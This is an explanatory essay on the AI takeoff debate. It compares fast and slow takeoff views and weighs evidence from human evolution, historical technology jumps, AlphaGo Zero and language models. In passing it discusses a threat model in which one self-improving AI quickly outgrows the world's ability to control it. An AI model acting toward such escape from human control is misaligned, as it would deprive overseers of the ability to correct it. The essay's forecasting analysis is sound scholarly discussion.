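# What observations each side of the AI takeoff debate says would change its mind

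## The fast and slow takeoff views, and what counts as evidence between them

In debates about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The idea that this period might be short goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research. The argument leaves the speed open, because that depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the whole series finishes within a finite and possibly short time. But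 if each round is harder and takes longer than the last, improvement could go on for centuries without an explosion.

A fast takeoff lasts between days and about a year, with little visible change in the world beforehand. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and AI has large visible effects before it far surpasses people. The slow view includes two camps that agree on little. Gradualists expect a steady transition that is still very rapid by historical standards, while explosion sceptics doubt that AI improving AI will cause an intelligence explosion.

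Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares the views by supposing that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or days. Gradualists also expect a feedback loop, but only once machines have automated the physical production behind AI as well. They therefore expect the effects to show earlier and the world to become unrecognisable over a period of years. Sceptics think automated science would speed research up modestly, or merely keep it from slowing down.

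### The people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for fast takeoff the longest. He debated it at length with the economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange that they and colleagues published as a book in 2013. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of a fast takeoff. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expects a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

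Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, long argued for a gradual takeoff. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it comes first, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact as human-level AI itself. He concludes that weaker systems will have transformed the world by the time strong ones arrive.

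Hanson, the oldest of the sceptics in this debate, specifically doubts that one project could outstrip everyone else. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for an explosion in the next few years is thin. The novelist Ramez Naam wrote two essays arguing against a sudden ascent of AI, and Hertling (2014) wrote a friendly rebuttal, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, by which he means people who accept that AI is improving fast but dispute how quickly and how far it will transform the world.

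These people have since changed their positions, some of them considerably, so the labels describe where each person started.

### Four questions in one

Takeoff speed bundles together four questions, which is one reason the two sides have so often talked past each other.

Estimates of how long takeoff will last depend heavily on where one starts and stops the clock. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson starts it when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and stops it when AI can do all of them. Assuming AI reaches that end point by 2100, he gives about a 25% chance that the transition takes less than a year and about a 50% chance that it takes less than three. When he counts only the tasks involved in AI research, the chances are about 10% and 30%. Both sets of estimates describe the same forecast. Davidson expects AI to automate its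 own research earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, the automation of AI research is already further along and the remaining stretch is shorter.

Will progress jump, or will it follow a trend? A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate: a system with abilities that the trend would have delivered ten years later is a ten-year discontinuity. Continuity and speed are separate matters, as CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out in its teaching material. An invented example makes this plain. Let the ability of AI systems, on some agreed measure, double in six months, then again in three, then in six weeks, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. There is no jump anywhere in this series, and anyone who had plotted the first few doublings could have forecast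 the next. Yet

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months,

and the first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, are complete a few hours short of a year. A real process would hit some limit, but it could cover a great deal of ground first. The image in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* is the face of Mount Everest, where no point stands much higher than the point beside it and skiing down would still be a terrible idea.

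Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky described a single AI that quickly outgrows the rest of the world's capacity to control it. Hanson expected many projects to advance roughly together, trading and borrowing from one another. He also expected fast progress, and has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months. Cotra observes that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country in front could probably impose its will on everyone else.

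Kokotajlo's forecast depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence, which the human brain has and today's language models lack. Once researchers find it and get it to do anything impressive, he thinks the remaining work to reach superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years. By his reading, *AI 2027* puts the same work at millions of person-years. He thinks it would take two years at most, and at the low end a single training run might be enough.

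### Timelines are a separate matter

Timelines concern when powerful AI arrives, and takeoff speed concerns how long AI takes to move beyond human ability once it begins to. The LessWrong post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects that people hear "slow takeoff" as "a long time from now", when those who used the term meant a smooth process that could well finish earlier. If AI developers use each generation of systems to build the next, progress is smooth and everything comes sooner. Christiano drew the same conclusion in a 2018 essay, writing that slow takeoff seemed to mean a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky, going through Christiano's essay in 2021, thought this phrasing disingenuous.

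People combine short or long timelines with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo has short timelines and expects a fast takeoff. Byrnes also expects a sharp takeoff, but in 2025 he guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives 2040 as Erdil's median date for full automation, and Erdil also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks it is common for people who do not worry much about extinction to expect powerful AI soon and a slow transformation afterwards. She suspects some of them reach their early dates by setting a low bar for "human-level", which automatically lengthens the takeoff that follows.

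So an observation can be strong evidence about when superintelligence will arrive without being evidence about how fast takeoff will be. Suppose that, after steady progress, a model released in 2027 does what most forecasters had expected in 2032. Everyone should shorten their timelines by about five years, but it would be just as uncertain as before whether the later transition to superintelligence will take two months or twenty years. The same distinction applies to forecasts. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That forecast is mainly about dates. To tell whether he has moved to the fast takeoff view, we would also need to know how much he expects the world to change before superintelligence arrives.

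### How an observation comes to count

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. One participant in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* named a claim about Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps little while the other parts stay slow, and added that a change of mind about it would make slow takeoff likely. Erdil told Patel that the main difference with Kokotajlo and Christiano was how far each believes in an explosion driven by software alone. In that scenario AI extracts more and more research from a fixed stock of computing power and data, until something like ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%. (Whether computing power would run short first is a dispute of its own.)

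People on the same side of the debate may have different cruxes. Solid evidence that automated research yields little extra progress would seriously weaken Kokotajlo's case, but it need not weaken Byrnes's.

Most cruxes can't be settled by looking up the answer, so people in the debate make conditional predictions, which state what one expects to see if a given view is true. Christiano's best-known prediction is that world output will double over some four-year interval before it doubles within a single year. Byrnes doesn't expect this, and thinks superintelligence will probably appear in a world not wildly different from that of 2025. Such predictions can test the two views only if they differ and the AI they concern exists. Byrnes's theory is hard to test this way because he expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, so he would expect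 a long run of smooth progress in language models anyway. Current systems can test his separate claim that language models will never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

How far an observation should move someone depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one view than under the other. The rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is

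posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a reader thinks slow takeoff is twice as likely as fast, so the prior odds on fast are 1 to 2, or one chance in three. Supporters of fast takeoff say there is a 30% chance that some AI system will leap ten years ahead of trend within two years, while supporters of slow takeoff say the chance is 10%. If the leap occurs, the likelihood ratio is 30/10 = 3, the odds become 3 to 2, and the reader gives fast takeoff a 60% chance. The table also shows the result if no leap occurs, along with two other situations.

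| Observation | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Likelihood ratio | Odds on fast afterwards | Probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leap occurs, forecast in advance | 30% | 10% | 3 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| No leap occurs | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 7 to 18 | 28% |
| AI gets better at programming | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The leap occurs, "predicted" afterwards | 20% | 10% | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

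Both sides expected better programming tools, so neither has reason to change its mind when they arrive, though the tools may be startling and may matter a great deal for other reasons. An uneventful two years counts only slightly against fast takeoff, because that view never implied that the leap was likely in that time.

The last row is a retrodiction, a claim that a theory would have predicted something already known. The supporters of fast takeoff give their 30% only after the leap. The reader thinks it equally likely that the theory really implied 30% and that, asked beforehand, its supporters would have said 10% like everybody else. The average is 20%, which removes a third of the evidential force. This can happen without bad faith, because even a theory's owner has to reconstruct what it implied if no number was recorded. In the *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*,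 from February 2026, the host asked Byrnes whether language models had gone further than he thought they could. Byrnes replied that he had never held a strong view either way, but that if forced to guess, he supposed he would have been surprised.

Because there are three camps, the evidence has to be weighed separately for each pair. A marked acceleration in AI research would count against the sceptics, but it would do little to decide between Kokotajlo and Christiano, who could both say they had predicted it.

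Judging each proposed test therefore requires knowing what each side said beforehand and how definitely, what happened, and what each side said afterwards. Someone who keeps their view after losing on a declared crux may have a good reason, such as a flaw in the test, or the question may never have been a crux for them.

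## Human evolution and past inventions as evidence for sudden jumps

Both sides have argued from how humans evolved and how inventions such as the aeroplane and the atomic bomb arrived. These arguments are retrodictions, because everyone involved knew this history before they had a theory of takeoff.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago, and a human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact. He argues that because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, a fairly small addition to an ape's brain must have made a huge range of abilities possible at once. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet people with much the same brains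 later built nuclear power stations. If a small change to a brain can have such a large effect, AI researchers may find a similar change, and they could then run the result on a hundred times as much hardware.

Christiano accepts that the jump happened but attributes it to what evolution was selecting for. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at technology or science, so evolution may have missed simple brain changes that would have greatly improved both. Selection does not favor a trait for benefits that only an animal's distant descendants will get. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group benefits enormously. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early and usefulness to rise fairly steadily. He expects this only of qualities that people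 are working to improve, and notes that other features of a technology change rapidly all the time.

He adds that the more plausible his explanation is, the less anyone can learn about intelligence from the human case. Let p be the probability, judged before looking at the human record, that evolution would neglect technological ability for a long time and then produce a jump by starting to select for it. If p is the same whether or not intelligence has a threshold, a jump had a chance of at least p even without one. With a threshold, the chance cannot exceed 1. So

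likelihood ratio in favour of a threshold ≤ 1/p.

How strongly human evolution supports a threshold depends on p, the probability that we would see the same evolutionary evidence if no threshold existed. The evidence can at most double the odds that a threshold exists if p is 50%, but it could multiply them by up to twenty if p is 5%.

Yudkowsky replies that theories built to excuse the few contradictory data points often have a low prior probability, which amounts to saying that p is small. He also calls Christiano's case an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution, then assumes that progress is smooth by default, without deriving how much ability each further investment in AI would produce. Yudkowsky does grant that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability, and that gradient descent, the step-by-step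 error correction that trains neural networks, follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

### What each side has to assume

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo found that Christiano's reply rests on two premises. The first is that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture, meaning learning from others and building on what they knew. The second is that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first premise a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%.

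On the first premise, both sides believe that some fairly simple change set our ancestors apart, but they disagree about whether a similar change would have been useful much earlier, in an animal whose other mental skills were weaker. If so, a designer who wanted culture from the start could have reached it gradually, and evolution's jump is evidence about how evolution works. Otherwise, the jump is evidence about intelligence itself.

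Christiano needs both premises to be true. If they are independent, Ngo's figures give a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of that. Yudkowsky's analogy holds if either premise is false, though he also has to assume that AI designs resemble brains closely enough for the lesson to apply. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considered the arguments speculative and thought they covered a small part of what matters.

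On the first premise, Ngo weighed three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture.

| Explanation | Ngo's probability that it is the main one | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until other mental skills are near human level | 40% | Yudkowsky |
| Culture would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% | Christiano |
| Culture is too complex to acquire until other mental skills are in place | 15% | Yudkowsky |

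He cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another in support of the view that culture becomes useful suddenly. If each copy of a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the chain of copies breaks on average at the tenth attempt (1/0.10). At 95%, it breaks at the twentieth, so a modest gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill lasts. But some skills are much easier to copy than others. They might cross their thresholds at different times, in which case the total stock of culture would grow gradually.

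The explanation that supports Christiano's view is that two obstacles weaken selection for language. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners need some protection against being deceived. Yet many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, often by starting among close relatives, and Ngo finds it hard to see why proto-culture, which would be even more useful, did not emerge the same way. He still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he can imagine breeders turning chimpanzees into much better cultural learners within a few thousand years.

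Ngo doubts the second premise because researchers overlook things too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also fail to specify what they want, and instead train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the ability generalises. A useful skill might then appear as abruptly as culture did in humans. Christiano replies that such jumps happen within single training runs but have not happened to the field as a whole. His reply has some force, since thousands of competing researchers are less likely than one team to miss the same simple improvement for long.

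*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by Quintin Pope, also argues against the analogy, on the grounds that the human jump was real but had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In Pope's account, evolution adjusts how the brain learns once per generation, while each brain takes billions of learning steps during its life and then loses nearly everything at death. Progress was bound to leap once people could pass on what they had learned. AI developers don't discard the results of billions of learning steps each time they make a small adjustment, so they can't get a similar leap by starting to keep them. Language models also learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the beginning.

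Biology may not be able to settle which account is right. Stout and Hecht (2017) call it puzzling that so few species adopted a strategy as beneficial as culture. They point out that evolutionary biologists usually work by comparing species, which is a poor way to explain something that happened once. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* adds that culture has been shaping human genes for about ten thousand generations. Human children, for example, absorb knowledge far better than young chimpanzees, but this may be a result of the original change and not its cause.

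### Aeroplanes, reactors and the history of technology

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked supporters of fast takeoff for historical examples of the pattern they had in mind. Yudkowsky's examples included humans, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. He agrees that every breakthrough has precursors, but denies that the precursors have a proportionate share of the effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction.

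In a nuclear chain reaction, a small difference in how fast neutrons multiply can decide whether the reaction dies out or grows enormously. Suppose a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and runs for 10,000 generations. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, practically none are left at the end. If the average is 1.001, there are about 22 million. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to behave similarly, going from mediocre to great self-improvement within a month or even an hour.

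Yudkowsky says the Wrights had built prototypes of their aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. When Christiano, Ngo and colleagues later discussed the case with him, they returned to Christiano's view that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered. Christiano thinks aviation became more like an industry as aeroplanes improved, and that few people had worked on flight before then partly because it did not yet matter much. If Christiano is right, the Flyer was a sudden success in a neglected field, which makes it a poor guide to a technology that already attracts enormous investment.

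The research group AI Impacts tried to count sudden jumps, because arguments from chosen examples can go on indefinitely. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Kokotajlo was one of its main authors. According to the *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. From these it picked measures that looked likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data.

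To measure a jump, the researchers work out how many years the earlier trend would have taken to deliver the same progress, then subtract the years that really passed. For explosives they used energy per unit of weight, with TNT as 1. This rose from 0.5 for gunpowder around the year 800 to 1.85 for the best chemical explosive in 1942. That is a factor of 3.7, or 1.89 doublings, in 1,142 years, so one doubling took about 605 years. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500, which is 2,432 times the 1942 record, or 11.25 doublings. The size of the jump is therefore

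11.25 × 605 − 3 ≈ 6,800 years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to seven thousand, and estimates more than three thousand under other assumptions about the earlier trend. The table lists three more of the large jumps.

| Event | Measure | Previous record | New record | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 14 knots | 455 knots | about 2,100 years |
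| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 26 knots | 106 knots | about 350 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 35 kelvin | 93 kelvin | about 140 years |

The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a century. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one. Many of the jumps came from sparse or erratic data, where almost any new point would look like a jump. After setting those aside, the researchers had ten events left that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of an established trend.

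Most of these jumps depend heavily on what one measures. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes the 1919 jump in transatlantic speed to the range of aeroplanes. The Wright Flyer was already about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, and all that progress showed up at once when one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. The speed record for aeroplanes themselves contains only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, a jump of 19 years. The telegraph's advantage was also narrow at first, because it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

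The nuclear jump disappears when explosives are compared by cost. AI Impacts estimates that the bombs of the 1940s cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, in 2014 money, or $111,000 including development. TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, but it does not suggest that nuclear explosives were cheaper. This fits Christiano's theory, which is about value for the effort spent. However, cost per ton does not capture the advantage of being able to destroy a city with one aircraft.

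Even the cause of the nuclear jump is disputed. Yudkowsky stresses the threshold at which a chain reaction sustains itself. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which would exist without any chain reaction. In *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer objects that physics alone doesn't explain why the bomb came suddenly, since producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work. A critic replies that people can make any discontinuity disappear by choosing a measure and time window that fit their story.

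### The dispute over base rates

Gradualists can use AI Impacts' results as a base rate for jumps in technology, as Ngo expected Christiano to do. But the rate depends heavily on how it is measured. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or 1% over a decade. Yet 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, and these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. The yearly rate is useful for estimating whether AI will jump by 2030, while the share of progress is a better guide to how much of the progress from today's AI to superintelligence might come in one jump. By that second measure, sudden jumps are unusual but far from negligible. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

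None of these rates comes from a representative sample. The researchers searched for jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They may still have missed some jumps, especially from new kinds of invention, because they could not score an invention with fewer than two earlier data points for comparison. They also measured few trends in overall value for money, because such data are hard to find.

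AI Impacts' most direct evidence on Christiano's theory comes from comparing two kinds of trend. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and contained 73 jumps, 32 of them equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Six trends tracked roughly what a product is for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and contained two jumps, neither of them large. This is what we should expect if progress is smooth wherever people are trying hardest, but six trends are very few, and single features are also easier to measure.

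A supporter of fast takeoff can instead point out that fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and that in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace checked this only quickly, but if it holds, jumps often start a period of faster progress.

Yudkowsky rejects smooth progress as the default assumption. In his view, gradualists treat each abrupt case as an exception and draw their expectations from competitive manufacturing, where many small innovations add up to slightly better products every year. Ngo also doubts that AI belongs with the technologies on the list, because training does most of the detailed design and the computing power for it keeps growing. If a new idea is more useful when more computing power is available, finding it late will cause a bigger jump than finding it early. He suggests looking at fields where an essential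 resource was getting exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing.

### How far this evidence can separate the two views

Human evolution is a single case, and each side has an explanation that fits it. Neither I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion nor Christiano's argument that weaker versions of a technology come first depends on it. The case should somewhat raise the odds of a threshold, but how much depends almost entirely on how natural one finds Christiano's explanation. Hardly anyone could have judged this without already knowing the outcome.

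The counts from AI Impacts were new information, but neither side had recorded how many of the trends it expected to jump, so they could not serve as a real test. A history with no large jumps would have been evidence against Yudkowsky, and frequent large jumps in what people were paying for would have been evidence against Christiano. The findings lie between these extremes and slightly favour Christiano on the measures closest to his theory. They provide little evidence about the explosion sceptics' views. Ngo thought it would be more useful to test both Christiano and Yudkowsky against the view, which Hanson defends, that human-level AI will merely move the world to faster exponential growth, since even Christiano's takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view allows.

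Current AI systems can test Christiano's premise that usefulness rises smoothly when developers aim at it. They test Yudkowsky's premise less well, because he allowed in 2021 that shallowly general systems might improve gradually for years before someone found the deeper generality that humans have. He described the language model GPT-3 as one such system and as less intelligent than a chimpanzee.

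Neither man has named a discovery about evolution that would change his mind. Ngo wanted more examples of evolution missing an important leap, which would support Christiano. He considered the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion as candidates.

Christiano has named one kind of technological evidence that could change his view. A reader of his essay suggested looking for new algorithms that suddenly made typical problems about a hundred times faster to solve by changing how running time grows with problem size. Christiano knew of no such case with a significant economic impact. He wrote that even one would make him a little more sympathetic to fast takeoff, and that his view would probably change a lot if they turned out to be common. Yudkowsky has asked for a clear case of the opposite kind, in which a precursor with 95% of the technology had at least 10% of the impact.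 He had trouble thinking of one, but did not say that finding one would change his mind.

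## Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero and language models

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated what to expect from AI in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011, years before anyone built systems that could test their expectations. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both rounds. Yudkowsky used "foom" for a fast, local rise in ability, in which one AI becomes far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. He added that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

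### What each man predicted

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to take over most thinking eventually, and thought economic growth might then speed up a great deal. They disagreed about the relative importance of architecture and content. Hanson defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its many small, separable ones. In a person, the basic design of the brain would be architecture, and the facts, routines and strategies it has learned would be content.

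Yudkowsky thought that intelligence comes mostly from architecture, and architecture mostly from deep insights. In 2011 he guessed that about ten major insights were still missing. He thought a small team might find the last few, build an AI that could rewrite its own code, and let it learn the rest by reading the internet. Hanson compared minds with cities. People want to be in New York because of the many specific things that others do there, so a better-planned city in the desert would attract few of them.

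Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted tools that would help his team build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky blamed weak feedback, saying that too little of what the team produced made it better at producing more.

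They also drew opposite lessons from Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. It improved some of them and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought the program lacked insight. Lenat decided that AI learned slowly because it knew so little, and he started a project called Cyc to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, while Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon.

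Hanson tried to estimate how many insights a foom would need. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he considered far too little. He thought an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about 66 doublings, to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that programmers would spend some years pushing the AI to a critical point. From there, he said, it would need two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and further growth would follow. Two to six orders of magnitude is 7 to 20 doublings, so the twenty insights that Hanson considered far too few would cover Yudkowsky's whole range.

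| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Where does ability mainly come from? | A few deep insights into architecture | Accumulated content and computing power |
| Do AI projects exchange what they learn? | Rarely, since differently built AIs can't use each other's knowledge | Often, through trade, leaks and shared standards |
| How far ahead does the first project get? | It can outgrow the rest of the world | It gains a modest lead, as in the industrial revolution |
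| How broad is one system? | Human-like skill at one job brings skill at many | Many specialised systems, in Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view |

Near the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson asked, "What evidence is there for a dense sequence of powerful architectural AI insights?" Yudkowsky listed things that "shouldn't happen, on my analysis". In one, programmers push an AI to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly. In another, many specialised AIs trade skills and take off together along a steady exponential curve. He allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly as far as average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

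The trading firm Jane Street hosted the 2011 debate. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. In Hanson's account, *Debating Yudkowsky*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave this result little weight because contrarians usually win such debates.

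Yudkowsky argued that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and that human reasoning has many specific flaws. He took both as signs that better architectures remained to be found. Hanson replied that brain chemistry could explain the correlation, and that any mind has to sacrifice some accuracy to save time and resources. He also predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and this prediction is the easiest to check today. He observed that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

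### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced the Go program AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. The original AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, given only the rules, and used a single network for both tasks. Before each move, the network guided a search through possible continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice and the game's winner. The improved network then made the next search better.

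AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, using four of Google's AI chips while its opponent used 48. A larger version that DeepMind trained for forty days beat the strongest earlier program by 89 games to 11.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his position over Hanson's. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was the main barrier to rapid gains, yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and produced a stronger player. One laboratory had done this without buying components from a wide market of AI firms. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that "reality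 held a more extreme position than I did", and that he hadn't predicted this and had lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of the many simple tools in computer science that outdo people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He had claimed that doing most of the work in an economy takes complicated combinations of such tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture, but he had never claimed that people had found all the tools.

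In a separate exchange about AI progress in Go, Hanson compared general AI to a nation. He argued that a firm can leap ahead with one secret innovation, but a nation combines so many activities that no single innovation changes much. He said the obvious way to convince sceptics like him was to assemble a dataset of software innovations and show that some class of AI programs makes unusually large and general leaps.

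Go is a weak test of whether content matters, because the rules alone can generate all the practice a player needs. Every game AlphaGo Zero played against itself gave it new examples with a reliable result. Nobody can generate data on a drug's side effects or customers' habits this way. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people still took centuries to learn it. He suggested that if Hanson's side now meant to rely on the real world being hard to learn, everyone should write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

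The three days of training also depended on a great deal of hardware. If a game lasts about 200 moves and the program spends 0.4 seconds on each, then

5 million × 200 × 0.4 seconds = 400 million seconds,

which is nearly 13 years of play. To fit that into three days, DeepMind had to run about 1,500 games at once. The four chips were only what the finished program needed to play, so Hanson could fairly point to computing power as part of the explanation.

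Hanson's reply has its own weakness, because if each success is just one more tool, hardly any single system can count against him. Earlier Go programs contained a lot of specialised knowledge, and DeepMind improved on them by removing it, a result that should be somewhat more likely if Yudkowsky is right. One of Hanson's readers called this result weak evidence for Yudkowsky and objected that Hanson treated it as practically none. Another, who found Hanson more convincing overall, said that long-run data showing AI gaining ability without becoming more complex would be a strong reason to switch sides, but that AlphaGo Zero was only one data point.

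Later programs provided evidence about the method's generality and DeepMind's lead. Within two months DeepMind presented AlphaZero. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes it as an algorithm that can learn any two-player strategy game from its rules, given enough hardware. The method was general, although each trained network played only one game. By May 2018, Facebook had used DeepMind's published methods to build and release a program that beat top Go professionals, although Yudkowsky had suggested that Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise might stop others from copying AlphaGo Zero.

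### Scoring the predictions on language models

Language models are a much better test because they can work on almost any subject people write about. Hanson had asked for this kind of evidence in his 2017 reply, where he wrote that the best way to learn whether strong, broad systems must be complex is to see how complex they turn out to be.

Language models have a simple basic design. Nearly all the leading ones descend from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which repeats the same kind of layer many times. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but with 175 billion adjustable numbers instead of 1.5 billion, and it could do many things that GPT-2 could not. This counts against Hanson, who expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of tools.

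The way language models developed also differs from what Yudkowsky described. In the 2008 debate he criticised researchers who hoped to get intelligence out of neural networks without understanding it. His example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a way of representing how causes and effects depend on one another, which has little to do with how language models work. He also suspected that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. The development of language models is closer to Hanson's remark about running old methods on cheaper hardware.

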